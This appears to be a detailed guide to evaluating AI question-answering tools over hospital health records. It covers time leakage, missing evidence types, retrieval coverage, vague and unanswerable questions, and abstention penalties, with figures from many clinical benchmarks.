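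In another case, the model had to predict at 16:18 whether a patient would die in the hospital. The patient died at 21:56 that evening. The original input included a discharge summary, stored at 08:19 the next morning, that recorded the death.

A model can get both questions right by reading the answer in the summary. In a hospital, the summary wouldn't exist yet, so a test with such leaks overstates how well the tool will work. The size of the effect is unknown. Wu and colleagues ran all their tests under the rule and didn't measure how much higher the scores would be without it.

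Simple lookups have the same problem, but it is less obvious. If a tester asks about day two of a stay and the tool has access to the diagnosis codes, it can report a kidney injury that doctors only recognised on day five. The answer would match the finished record, so a grader would probably accept it.

### How models do on time questions

*TIMER* includes a benchmark of questions that need evidence from several dates. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote the questions from real records that cover about three and a half years on average, and three clinicians checked a sample of 100. An LLM judge marked 58.0% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model from Meta, as correct. After Llama was trained on 5,000 similar questions with dated evidence, the judge marked 64.7% of its answers as correct but only 46.3% as complete.

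Some of the untrained model's errors are the kind a hospital should look for. When asked how a patient's weight had changed over the past year, it described a rise from 61.9 to 68 kg in 2021, but the patient was down to 64 kg in January 2023. When asked for a child's height at age nine, it gave a measurement from age eight. It also reported that a patient's hearing had improved when the record showed no improvement.

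Testers have to decide before grading how strictly to read a phrase like "the past year". Cui and colleagues present the trained model's answer about the patient's weight as an example of keeping to the right period. The answer compared 68 kg on December 18, 2021 with 64 kg on January 21, 2023, 13 months later. By a strict reading, the first value is about five weeks too old, though most doctors would accept it.

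*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) tested how the age of the evidence affects accuracy, using 1,000 questions about 100 patients with 17 to 64 admissions each. The histories are artificial doctor–patient conversations based on MIMIC-IV records. In one setup, the model received only the newest admissions, up to 7,000 tokens. In others, a search of the whole history selected the same amount of text for the model.

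| Model | Newest admissions only, evidence 0–2 admissions back | Newest admissions only, evidence 21 or more back | Search, evidence 21 or more back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.8% | 36.1% | 61.1% |
| GLM-4-9B | 83.8% | 39.8% | 59.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.9% | 53.8% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.3% | 31.7% | 50.3% |

Search helped with old evidence, but with the simplest kind of search, accuracy still fell the further back the evidence was for three of the four models. These models are small, and larger ones would probably do better. But even a larger model would miss evidence from earlier admissions if a vendor sent it only the newest part of the record to save money.

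That makes the second column of figures surprisingly high. An average history is about 35,000 tokens long, so 7,000 tokens hold roughly six admissions. Evidence from 21 admissions ago was almost certainly missing, yet the models got between 32% and 54% of those questions right. They may have guessed or found a later mention of the same fact, so a correct answer about the distant past doesn't prove that the tool found the original evidence.

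Accuracy also depended on the kind of question. When the search combined original passages with extracted facts, the four models averaged 84% on questions about the reasons for a care decision within one admission, 56% on comparing admissions, 52% on how a condition progressed and 48% on how often something happened. The Munich agent also did worse on questions that needed several dates, though its drop was much smaller. Akinrele and colleagues used two LLM judges, which disagreed on about a fifth of the answers, so small differences in these figures mean little.

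A fixed window can also be too short for newer models. In the *ClinSeekAgent* tests, EHR-Bench's original inputs covered at most 100 events from the previous 24 hours. On a score that penalises both missed and extra items, Claude Opus 5 rose from 61.7 to 63.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol from 57.8 to 59.3 when the agent could search everything available before the question time. For patients whose records exceeded 250,000 tokens, the gains were larger, at 4.6 and 5.3 points respectively.

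In one of these cases, GPT-5.6 Sol had to predict which unit a patient would go to next. The best clue was a similar visit two weeks earlier. The model missed that visit when the whole record was in the prompt, but found it when working as an agent, after widening the period it searched.

Models struggle with questions about time even when no patient record is involved. *ChronoMedKG* (2026) tested medical knowledge such as the age at which a disease's symptoms appear, and models scored 30.1 points lower on questions about time than on other questions. A tool could therefore find every date in a chart and still misjudge whether a symptom appeared unusually early. Hospitals should test these two abilities with separate questions.

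### A test on a frozen record

1. **Freeze the record.** For each test question, choose a date and time and hide everything that staff couldn't see then, including details added later to older rows. Set the tool's clock to the same moment. If the hospital's research database keeps only corrected values, the team can save copies of selected records several times a day for a few weeks and test on those.

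2. **Ask the same question at two times.** Some pairs should have a new result in between, like the creatinine at 08:00 and 10:00, and the answer should change. Other pairs should have nothing new, and a question about the latest value should get the same answer. If the tool misses a result that was already in the chart, it may be reading a copy of the record that updates only overnight.

3. **Change the wording of the period.** Ask about "today", "the last 24 hours" and "since yesterday" at 08:00, when the three cover different periods. Include a patient who came in before midnight and one with an earlier admission, so that a wrong starting point changes the answer.

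4. **Include late entries and copied notes.** Staff often enter a dose hours after giving it, and many write today's note by copying yesterday's and editing it. The time rule doesn't remove an outdated copied note, because the note really was in the chart.

| Test case | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse gives the first vancomycin dose at 02:00 and records it at 07:00 | At 06:30: has the patient had vancomycin? | No dose on record yet |
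| The same dose, with a blood sample at 06:00 | At 08:00: was the sample before or after the first dose? | After, by four hours |
| Wednesday's note repeats Monday's "creatinine stable at 1.0", but Tuesday's result was 1.9 | On Wednesday, before the correction: is creatinine stable? | No. It rose to 1.9 on Tuesday, and the note is out of date. |

A tool that sorts by entry time will put the 06:00 sample before the dose. In the last case, a search by meaning may well rank Wednesday's note first, because it is recent and its wording is almost the same as the question's.

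5. **Remove the evidence.** Take the result or note that contains the answer out of the test copy and ask again. If the tool still gives the right answer, look for another source in the record. If there isn't one, the tool guessed, and the question is a poor test of whether it can find old information.

6. **Run the test once without freezing.** The difference between the two scores shows how much later information was helping. Any question that the tool gets right only on the unfrozen record needs a closer look, starting with whether a discharge summary gave away the answer.

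## Testing answers that need notes, images and outside records

A tool can stay within every time limit and still miss evidence in a document it can't read. Suppose the patient on vancomycin came from another hospital, where staff gave the first dose on Sunday. The time of that dose is in a scanned transfer letter, the baseline creatinine is in the other hospital's laboratory system, and the later results are in the local laboratory table. A tool that reads only local tables will treat Monday's dose as the first. If creatinine had already risen by Monday, the tool will use the raised value as the baseline and may report no change.

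### What the benchmarks leave out

Besides tables, a hospital record can contain notes, radiology images and reports, waveforms such as heart tracings, scanned letters, and records from other hospitals. Some facts are in only one of these. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) turned 300,720 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries into tables and compared them with MIMIC's existing tables. MIMIC had no table of physical examination findings or of the medications patients went home on. The summaries listed medications taken before admission for more than twice as many admissions as MIMIC's tables did, and had ten times as many entries about medical history. Three doctors checked samples and found 92% to almost 100% of the extracted items correct, depending on the section, so extraction errors can't explain differences that large.

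Part of this gap is specific to MIMIC. For example, MIMIC records allergies mainly as diagnosis codes, while many hospital systems keep a separate allergy list. Each hospital therefore has to work out which facts are only in its notes.

Newer benchmarks combine several kinds of evidence. EHRXQA (2023) added chest X-rays to tables. Wu and colleagues built ClinSeek-Bench to test ClinSeekAgent. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced EHR-ReasonCon, which tests whether a model can check notes against tables. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has tasks on six kinds of data.

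| Test | Tables | Notes | Radiology reports | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRSQL, CLINSQL, EHR-Complex | Yes | No | No | No |
| EHRNoteQA | No | Discharge summaries | No | No |
| EHR-ReasonCon | Yes | Discharge, physician and nursing notes | No | No |
| EHRXQA | Yes | No | No | Chest X-rays |
| ClinSeek-Bench | Yes | Mainly discharge summaries | Yes | Chest X-rays |
| HealthAgentBench | Yes | Free text in some tasks | X-ray reports | X-rays, CT, MRI, pathology slides |
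| Munich myeloma test (not public) | Laboratory values | Discharge summaries, pathology reports, tumour board records and others | Yes | No |

None of these tests includes waveforms, scanned letters or another hospital's own records. Liu and colleagues also compared 16 medical agent benchmarks by data type, with no category for waveforms or scans. A MIMIC discharge summary may mention treatment at another hospital, but by then a doctor has already read the outside letter and picked out what matters. A hospital that receives many transfers has to build this part of the test itself.

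### How errors multiply

The question about the transferred patient needs three pieces of evidence. If a tool finds each one 90% of the time, and the misses are independent, it finds all three

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or about 73% of the time. With five pieces the figure is 59%, and with ten it is 35%.

The misses may be related. If one faulty link to the other hospital blocks access to both the letter and the outside results, the tool will find all three pieces more than 73% of the time, and at most 90%. If the misses never coincide, it will find all three 70% of the time.

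The same overall figure can have different causes. A tool that finds each of two laboratory results 98% of the time but the letter only 75% of the time will find all three 72% of the time. A better search of the laboratory data would barely help, so testers should record the success rate for each piece separately.

A tool can retrieve all the relevant documents and still give a wrong answer. Moll and colleagues had two reviewers check whether the documents that the Munich agent cited supported 96 of its answers. Eighteen answers had no support. For 15 of them, the agent had not retrieved the relevant document, and for the other three it had retrieved the document but left it out of the answer. On questions that required several criteria, the agent's errors came more from combining evidence wrongly than from failing to find it.

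### X-rays, CT and MRI

EHRXQA was an early attempt to test answers that draw on both tables and images. Its questions include whether a chest X-ray shows a certain finding and what changed between two X-rays. Wu and colleagues combined it with MedMod, a set of prediction tasks about intensive care patients, to compare results when the evidence is supplied with results when an agent has to find it.

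Each of 989 questions was tested in two versions. In one, the model received the data and X-rays that the original benchmark had selected. In the other, it received little more than the patient's identifier, the question time and, where needed, the X-ray's identifier, and had to search the record and run image tools itself. Both versions hid anything that staff could not yet have seen. Other tests put the whole record in the prompt or limited the agent to a single round of searches.

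The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's items that are right) with recall (the share of the right items that the model gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| How the model got its evidence | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by the original benchmark | 66.5 | 60.0 |
| Whole record in the prompt | 66.6 | 60.3 |
| Agent, one round of searches | 62.6 | 61.2 |
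| Agent, repeated searches | 68.8 | 62.5 |

Repeated searches let an agent follow up on what it finds. In one case, the first search found an order for a CT scan and a record that the patient had previously taken a blood thinner. The agent then looked for the CT report, which described a large bleed in the brain, and predicted that doctors would give a drug to reverse the blood thinner. When limited to one round of searches, the agent didn't retrieve the report, and it predicted that doctors would give the blood thinner, which would be dangerous for a patient with a bleed.

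Most of the improvement over supplied evidence came from the 120 phenotype questions, which ask for all the acute and chronic conditions of an intensive care stay. On these, Claude Opus 5 gained 10.5 points and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 15.8. On the other 869 questions, their gains work out to about 1 point and 0.7 points. A doctor who asks what an X-ray shows would probably notice little difference.

The agent may also have answered some image questions largely from text, because it could read any radiologist's report finished before the question time. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the agent found a report of a cloudy area in the right upper lung, ran an image tool on the X-ray and answered pneumonia. That is a sensible way to work, but it doesn't show how well the agent would read an X-ray that no radiologist has reported yet. A hospital could test this by hiding the report and asking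 the question again.

HealthAgentBench has results for newer models and harder images. Liu and colleagues gave six agents one attempt at each of 75 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed the most, 43 (57.3%), but the results varied greatly by type of task:

| Task | Best result | Agents with that result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that need database queries and calculations | 6 of 6 | Opus 5.5 |
| Selecting tumour areas on pathology slides | 9 of 10 | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 |
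| Finding planted errors in hospital tables | 4 of 8 | Opus 5.5 |
| Identifying abnormalities on CT | 3 of 10 | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol |
| Questions about MRI | 2 of 10 | GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 |

The scoring rule lowers the CT results because an agent passes a task only if it labels every abnormality on the scan correctly. If a scan had ten labels and the agent got each one right 90% of the time, it would pass only about 35% of such tasks. But the agents also disagreed with the reference labels after examining the relevant slices closely, so the rule doesn't fully explain the low results.

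Most of the task categories focus on one kind of data, so a high total score is weak evidence that an agent can combine several kinds. For now, a hospital should probably want its tool to answer CT and MRI questions from the radiologist's report, and should check that the answers cite the report.

### When notes and tables disagree

When a tool reads several sources, they will sometimes contradict each other. To build EHR-ReasonCon, eight annotators took 8,042 items from 105 MIMIC-III notes and checked whether the patients' tables supported them. For "Abd: soft, distended", for example, they would look for a matching abdominal examination.

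The tables did not support 42% of the items from discharge summaries, compared with 16% from physicians' notes and 17% from nursing notes. The annotators gave the same label to items that the tables contradicted and items that the tables lacked, so not all of these are mistakes in the notes. Still, a test that uses only discharge summaries, as EHRNoteQA does, relies on the note type that matched the tables least.

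Kwon and colleagues also built EHR-Inspector, which does this checking with a language model in four steps:

1. It splits the note into parts and converts phrases such as "postoperative day 3" into dates.
2. It picks out the items that the tables could contain.
3. It drops past history and future plans, which the tables for the current stay usually don't cover.
4. It searches the tables for each remaining item and decides whether they support it.

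Without the third step, precision fell from 72.3% to 62.9%. A hospital's own checking tool would need a similar step to avoid false alarms about operations from years ago.

Using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, EHR-Inspector scored an F1 of 71.0 on MIMIC-III discharge summaries and 68.7 on those from MIMIC-IV, under the more lenient of two scoring rules. Both databases come from the same Boston hospital, so this small drop is little evidence of how the tool would perform elsewhere. Renaming the tables and columns lowered the score about twice as much, from 74.4 to 69.7.

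The most common error for all four models tested was stopping the search too early. A model can then report a false contradiction because it never opened the table containing the supporting entry.

A question-answering tool also has to do something about a contradiction once it finds one. The hospital should include some known conflicts in its test and agree on the answers beforehand:

| What the sources contain | Question | Expected answer |
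|---|---|---|
| A note lists vancomycin, but the administration record has no dose | Has the patient had vancomycin? | No recorded dose, although a note lists the drug |
| The transfer letter gives the first dose as Sunday, and the local record gives it as Monday | When did vancomycin start? | Sunday at the other hospital, Monday here |
| The medication list includes metoprolol, but in today's note the doctor wrote that the patient stopped it last month | Is the patient taking metoprolol? | Probably not. The list seems out of date. |

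A simple rule such as "trust the tables over the notes" would give the wrong answer in the last case and incomplete answers in the other two.

### Searching a long record or reading all of it

Neither RAG nor full-context input is consistently better on long records. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs* (Myers, Dligach and colleagues, 2025) compared them on three tasks and found them about equal when the model could take in 128,000 tokens. In Munich, iterative RAG and full context also tied overall. On the ten longest records, all above roughly 245,000 tokens, iterative RAG scored 63.9%, full context 61.8% and the agent 75.3%.

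The later journal version of the Munich study, *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, also tested iterative RAG with the agent's written clinical instructions. With these instructions, iterative RAG matched the agent on the shortest records, but they made no difference on the longest ones. A clinic with short records might therefore get most of the benefit from good instructions, without an agent.

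Whether full context or RAG does better can also depend on the kind of question. AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, compared the two methods on 185 EHRNoteQA questions about patients with more than 8,000 tokens of notes. Full context did better on 54% of the questions about changes over time, and RAG on 37%. For questions about discharge instructions, the patient's condition or the course of the stay, RAG did better on 62% and full context on 28%. The methods were even on specific facts such as a drug or a laboratory value. A language model sorted the questions into these groups with about 85% accuracy, so the percentages are approximate.

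Search settings can affect the results as much as the method does. With Qwen2.5 32B, a 2024 model, the correctness score on these questions rose from 60 to 73 out of 100 when the search returned 15 passages instead of 5. Buyers of a RAG tool should ask how many passages it retrieves and whether they can change that number.

As in Munich, the better method can change with the model. On one set of 889 questions in *ClinTraceBench* (2026), Claude Haiku scored 42.7% with retrieval and 34.9% with full context, while Claude Sonnet scored 43.2% and 47.4%.

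Wu and colleagues limited full-context input to 100,000 tokens, and 952 of their 1,800 text questions involved patient records that exceeded this limit. Cutting the oldest data had little effect on scores. Even for records above 250,000 tokens, the agent scored only 2.1 points higher than full-context input with the shortened record when using Claude Opus 5, and 1.3 points higher when using GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of those questions were about future events, which depend heavily on recent ones, so the result doesn't apply to questions about the distant past.

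### Measuring how much of the relevant record the tool read

When an answer is wrong, the score alone doesn't show whether the tool failed to open the right document or misread it. To find out, a clinician first marks every document and result that a full answer to each test question needs. The tester then checks the tool's log to see which of them reached the model:

coverage = relevant items that reached the model / all relevant items

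If the clinician marks eight items as necessary to answer a question and the model receives six, coverage is 75%. The tester should also count the questions with 100% coverage, because one missing item can make an answer wrong. The share of the whole record that the tool read is much less useful, because a tool could read 2% of a long record and have everything it needs, or read 90% and miss a necessary transfer letter.

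If the vendor won't provide logs, citations are a partial substitute. Akinrele and colleagues discarded citations to text the model had not received, traced each remaining excerpt to its admission, and compared those admissions with the ones that held the evidence. This method underestimates coverage when a model uses a document without citing it.

Good citations don't guarantee a correct answer either. When the Munich agent's answer differed from the experts', reviewers rated it as fully supported by the cited documents in 50% to 62% of cases, depending on question difficulty. Some of these answers were defensible, but others may have relied on a document that a later one had superseded.

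Some evidence suggests that reading more widely helps. Wu and colleagues trained a small open-weight model on records of how GPT-5.6 Sol had searched. After training, the model opened 72% of the available tables, up from 36%, and read imaging or discharge notes for 74% of questions, up from 12%. Its F1 score rose from 19.5 to 35.6. The training also taught it to write more complex queries, so the improvement can't be attributed to wider reading alone.

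An agent can also lose information after reading it. To save space, some agents replace their search history with a running summary. *AgentEHR* (Liao, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) found that this replacement lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's F1 score from 0.250 to 0.224, although it helped some weaker models. Keeping the full history and adding a summary raised the score to 0.261. The log should therefore show both what the agent opened and what was still in the model's input when it wrote the answer.

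### Removing one kind of evidence at a time

The frozen-record test hides a single result or note. Hiding a whole kind of evidence shows how much the tool depends on it. AlMannaa and colleagues did this with notes, using EHRNoteQA questions in two formats. These are the results for Qwen2.5 32B:

| Notes the model received | Open-ended questions (score out of 100) | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
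| Only the relevant notes | 76.0 | 90.3% |
| All notes | 67.9 | 91.0% |
| All except the relevant notes | 25.6 | 58.7% |
| None | 0.7 | 58.3% |

The model answered more than half of the multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing any notes, so a hospital should use open-ended questions for this test. The score of 25.6 without the relevant notes may reflect more than guessing, because other notes may repeat the same facts.

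Qwen2.5 7B scored 39 out of 100 on questions about radiology reports without being given the reports, while the larger 32B model scored 4. AlMannaa and colleagues take this as a sign that smaller models had memorised more of the data. Guessing is another possible explanation, since many reports contain the same normal findings. In either case, a hospital needs to know whether its tool will answer questions about a report it doesn't have.

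A hospital can run a similar test on each kind of evidence:

1. Write about 20 questions for each kind the tool is supposed to use, such as tables, notes, radiology reports, images, scanned letters and outside records. List every place in the record where each answer appears.
2. Ask all the questions with the complete record, and keep those that the tool gets right every time in several runs.
3. Hide one kind of evidence, along with any copies. Doctors often paste radiology findings into their notes, and Wu and colleagues found a copy of the discharge summary inside an admissions table.
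4. Ask again, sort the answers, then restore the evidence and hide the next kind.
5. Repeat a few questions with the evidence in place but the connection to it switched off. The tool should report that it couldn't open the scanned letters, which is different from finding that there are none.

For the transferred patient, the tester might hide the scanned letter and ask when the patient first received vancomycin. With the letter available, the correct answer was Sunday.

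| Answer without the letter | What it means |
|---|---|
| Monday at this hospital, with a warning that records from the other hospital are missing | The tool noticed the loss |
| Sunday, citing an admission note | The note repeats the date, so the tester missed a copy |
| Sunday, with no valid source | The tool guessed, or it can still reach the letter |
| Monday, with no warning | The tool did not notice the loss |

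The last answer is the most dangerous because it is a dose from a real table and the doctor has no reason to doubt it. The tester should count these answers separately for each kind of evidence, since a tool may reliably detect a missing laboratory result but never detect a missing letter.

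## Choosing the questions, including vague and unanswerable ones

A tester who hides a transfer letter asks a clear question and already knows the answer, but a doctor on a ward may type "creat since vanc?" and leave the tool to work out the drug, the dates and the baseline. Other questions have no answer in the record. Most public benchmarks contain few vague or unanswerable questions, largely because of how their makers collected them.

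### Where benchmark questions come from

The same need can reach a test in very different words. These versions are invented:

| Source | How the creatinine question might look |
|---|---|
| Template | What was the maximum creatinine of patient 1001 since 03/2105? |
| Staff survey, after editing | Has patient 1001's creatinine increased since the first vancomycin prescription? |
| Language model reading a discharge summary | How did the patient's renal function change during vancomycin treatment? |
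| Patient | My dad went in with an infection and now his kidneys are bad. Was it the antibiotic?? |
| Clinician's request to an assistant | Summarize renal function since antibiotics started |
| Consultation between doctors | Creatinine still high a month after vancomycin. What workup do you suggest? |
| Ward | creat since vanc? |

Developers can use templates to generate thousands of questions with known answers, but the resulting dataset leaves out any question that no template covers. MIMICSQL's templates, for example, cover only five tables.

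To build EHRSQL, Lee and colleagues asked hospital staff what they would say to an AI speaker that could read health records, and collected 1,742 questions. They told staff to avoid vague questions, questions that need outside knowledge, and questions about the reasons for a clinical decision. They then filtered out the remaining vague questions, merged duplicates and added variants of their own, which produced 174 answerable templates and 56 unanswerable ones. Some ambiguity returned when they reworded the questions, but the survey can't measure how often staff ask vague questions without being told to avoid them.

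Staff also asked questions about costs. The team could not answer these from MIMIC-III or eICU, so they added a cost table filled with random numbers. This is enough to test whether a tool can write the query, but not how it would perform with a real billing system.

When a language model generates questions from a document, as GPT-4 did for EHRNoteQA, the questions tend to be about things the document contains. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) adds follow-up questions, with 967 conversations and 16,072 question–answer pairs that medical experts checked. It still uses only discharge summaries, so every question is about a hospital stay that has already ended.

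*A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* (2025) introduced ArchEHR-QA, which is based on patients' questions from messages about hospital stays on public health forums. The team did not have the posters' own notes, so it matched each message by hand to a suitable MIMIC note, according to *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025). A clinician then restated the question and wrote an answer of about 75 words. The 2026 version has 167 cases, according to *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026). Another entrant's paper, *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), describes patients' questions as often long, informal and emotional. That makes the set useful for a hospital that wants to let patients query their own records, but doctors' questions tend to be too short.

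Fleming, Lozano and colleagues (2023) came closer to clinicians' own wording in *MedAlign*. They asked 15 clinicians to imagine a typical case and write an instruction that would make their work easier. The clinicians wrote without seeing patient records, which protected privacy but meant that the team had to match each instruction to a patient afterwards. For 74% of the instructions that applied to patients in general, at least one of a search program's top five suggestions was relevant.

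The 1,314 instructions were spread very unevenly. Internal medicine supplied 492, radiology 402 and neurology 320, while surgery supplied 12 and primary care 3. One person wrote 278, or 21% of the total. After the team removed near-duplicates, 983 remained, and 303 of these have reference answers:

| Kind of request | All 983 | The 303 with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve and summarize | 68% | 74% |
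| Care planning | 14% | 7% |
| Calculation and scoring | 7% | 4% |
| Diagnosis support | 3% | 1% |
| Other, including translation | 8% | 14% |

Only four diagnosis requests have an answer to score against, so a MedAlign score mostly measures how well a tool finds and summarizes information for a few specialties. That may suit a hospital whose staff mainly want to look things up, but a surgical department would learn little from it.

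*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of imagined cases by adapting 100 tasks in 21 specialties from real e-consults, in which a primary care doctor sends a written question to a specialist, who reads the record and replies. The records come from Stanford, with dates and some clinical values altered. An agent has to find the data, reason about it, place any orders and write the note, with an average of 27 tool calls per task.

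The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt, and Claude Opus 4.6 was next with 32%. These figures are not comparable to accuracy on chart questions, because each task has six or seven checkpoints on average and an agent has to pass all of them. Of GPT-5.5's failed checkpoints, 10% involved retrieving data and 42.5% involved clinical reasoning. In many of the reasoning failures, the agent took a broadly correct approach but left out a detail such as a dose or a monitoring plan.

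E-consults are also harder than most chart questions, because a doctor sends one only after deciding to ask a specialist. PhysicianBench gives the agent a full instruction with the date, the agent's role, the steps and the expected output, instead of the doctor's original message. It also leaves out conversation, images and most inpatient work, so although it is built on real cases, it has no shorthand questions like "creat since vanc?".

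### Vague questions and users who change course

Before building EHR-ChatQA, Lee and colleagues reviewed the logs of text-to-SQL queries at a large academic medical centre. They found value mismatch and vague questions, two problems that earlier benchmarks had mostly missed. "Show me recent labs" doesn't specify which tests or how far back to look. "How many emergency patients are there?" is ambiguous in a less obvious way, because MIMIC-IV records both the urgency of an admission and whether the patient came through the emergency room, and the two counts differ.

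A fixed list of questions can't test whether a tool clears up such doubts, so the team simulated the user:

1. Annotators write a goal, a reference query and its answer. Some of the goals come from the medical centre's logs and others from EHRSQL.
2. A language model plays the user. It knows the goal but can't see the database or the answer, and it has to start with a vague question.
3. The agent asks for details, searches the tables and stored values, and runs its queries.
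4. Another model reads the finished conversation. If the simulated user broke its instructions, the team discards the conversation and runs it again.
5. A program compares the agent's result with the reference.

The fourth step matters because simulated users also make mistakes, which would otherwise be counted against the agent. In 42% of the discarded conversations, the simulated user had left out a condition, and in another 20% it had ended the conversation too early.

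In one kind of task where the user changes course, the user asks about Lipitor, a brand of cholesterol drug, for a patient whose record lists only the generic name, atorvastatin. The agent reports that there is no Lipitor, and the user then asks about the generic version without naming it. These are the average success rates for a single attempt, with the tasks where the user only adds conditions for comparison:

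| Model | User adds conditions | User changes course |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 81.3% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 64.5% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.7% | 21.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.5% | 14.2% |

Every model lost more than half of its accuracy. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better on both kinds of task. When the user changed course, the conversations were hardly any longer (5.8 exchanges with the user, against 5.5), but the agents did more work in the database, making 12.1 tool calls instead of 7.8.

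The change of course explains only part of the drop, because the team also deliberately gave these tasks harder value mismatches. The script is a little artificial too, since most doctors would probably prefer a tool that checked for atorvastatin straight away. A hospital can still use the idea by writing follow-up questions that depend on the first answer, such as "if she's not on a statin, when did she stop?"

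*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) adds simulated patients to the conversation. Its benchmark, built from MIMIC-IV cases, covers four clinical scenarios and combines doctors' unstated requests with patients' unclear statements.

### Unanswerable questions and abstention

Some questions need no clarification because no rewording would help. The right response is then abstention, which means declining to answer because the record does not support one. It is easy to confuse this with a negative answer:

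| Question | What the tool can see | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Has the patient had vancomycin? | Complete dose records without vancomycin | No recorded dose |
| When did she start vancomycin? | The same records | She has no recorded dose, so there is no start date |
| Has she signed the consent form? | No data on consent | Decline, and explain that the tool has no consent data |
| Will her creatinine be normal by Friday? | Results up to today | Decline to predict |

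A tool that declined the first question would be wrong, because the record does answer it.

Whether a question is answerable depends on the data the tool is connected to. EHRSQL's unanswerable questions include the date of the next check-up, the name of the primary care doctor and whether the patient has signed a consent form. MIMIC has none of this information, but many hospital systems have all of it. A tool trained on EHRSQL to decline such questions might still decline them in a hospital whose records contain the answers.

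Plain accuracy gives a tool no reason to decline, since a wrong answer and no answer both score 0. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling*, used a different rule for a contest with 934 answerable and 233 unanswerable test questions:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | +1 | −c | 0 |
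| Unanswerable question | – | −c | +1 |

The final score is the average over all questions, as a percentage. The penalty c is the number of correct responses that one wrong answer cancels out, which was 10 in the contest.

Suppose two tools face 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable questions. Tool A always answers. It gets 72 of the 80 right and 8 wrong, and it makes up an answer to all 20 of the others. Tool B sometimes declines. Of the 80, it gets 60 right and 2 wrong and declines 18. Of the 20, it declines 18 and answers 2. With a penalty of 10, their scores are:

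Tool A: (72 − 10 × 28) / 100 = −208%

Tool B: (60 + 18 − 10 × 4) / 100 = 38%

| Penalty | Tool A | Tool B | A tool that declines everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 78% | 20% |
| 1 | 44% | 74% | 20% |
| 10 | −208% | 38% | 20% |

Tool A gets 90% of the answerable questions right, compared with 75% for the other tool, but under the contest's rule it scores far lower than a tool that never answers anything.

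The penalty also implies how sure a tool should be before it answers. If a question is answerable and the tool has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average and declining earns 0. Answering therefore pays only when

p > c / (c + 1)

With a penalty of 1, the tool should answer when it is more than 50% sure, but with a penalty of 10 it needs to be about 91% sure.

The winning team in the contest scored 88.2% without a penalty and 81.3% with a penalty of 10 for each wrong answer. That difference works out to 8 wrong answers among 1,167 questions. The last-place team gave 849 wrong answers and scored −713%.

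A higher penalty for wrong answers could have changed the ranking. AIRI NLP had more correct responses than Saama Technologies, but also more wrong answers (29 compared with 20). With a penalty of 10, AIRI NLP led by 44.0% to 36.1%. With any penalty above about 20, Saama would have led. A hospital should therefore set its penalty before seeing any results, and it could reasonably choose a higher one for questions about allergies than for questions about dates of birth.

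One-fifth of the questions in the competition's validation and test sets were unanswerable, and one team used that proportion to decide how often its system should decline to answer. A hospital's tool won't have this advantage, because nobody knows in advance what proportion of the questions asked on a ward will be unanswerable.

### Checking a query before it runs

A hospital can also add a checker between a text-to-SQL tool and the database. SCARE, from November 2025, tests such checkers on 4,200 items, each containing a question and a query that another model wrote. The checker must keep a correct query, repair a wrong one, flag a vague question or reject an unanswerable one. Each case makes up a quarter of the items.

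Lee and colleagues tried several designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash. One did everything in a single pass. Another sorted the questions first and looked at the query only if the question seemed answerable. A third handled the whole task together, but received the sorter's classification as a hint and checked its own output.

| Share handled correctly | Single pass | Sort first | Sorter's opinion as a hint |
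|---|---|---|---|
| Correct queries kept | 97.9% | 80.4% | 95.9% |
| Wrong queries repaired | 49.6% | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| Vague questions flagged | 31.6% | 36.4% | 39.0% |
| Unanswerable questions rejected | 70.7% | 93.0% | 86.8% |

Unanswerable questions are probably much rarer in a hospital than in SCARE, so sorting first is less useful there, even though it looks safest if those questions are the main worry. Suppose 1,000 questions include 900 with a correct query and 50 that are unanswerable. Compared with the single pass, sorting first would reject about 11 more unanswerable questions but lose about 157 more correct queries, and doctors would soon stop using a tool like that. Using the sorter's output as a hint would reject 8 more and lose only 18.

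All the designs were poor at detecting vague questions. The third design caught 96% of small talk and 91% of requests beyond what SQL can do, but only 33% of short, vague questions such as "Patient status?" and 31% of questions with a vague word such as "enough". When the question was "Sodium?", some models accepted a query that returned only the word "Sodium".

That query is useless, but it is debatable whether a tool should always ask what "Sodium?" means. A doctor who types it with one patient's chart open almost certainly wants the latest blood sodium. A sensible local rule is for the tool to ask when the possible interpretations would lead to different decisions, and otherwise to answer and state its assumption, for example "latest blood sodium, 06:00 today". SCARE can't test this rule because each item is a single question without a conversation.

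### Mapping a query log onto MedHELM

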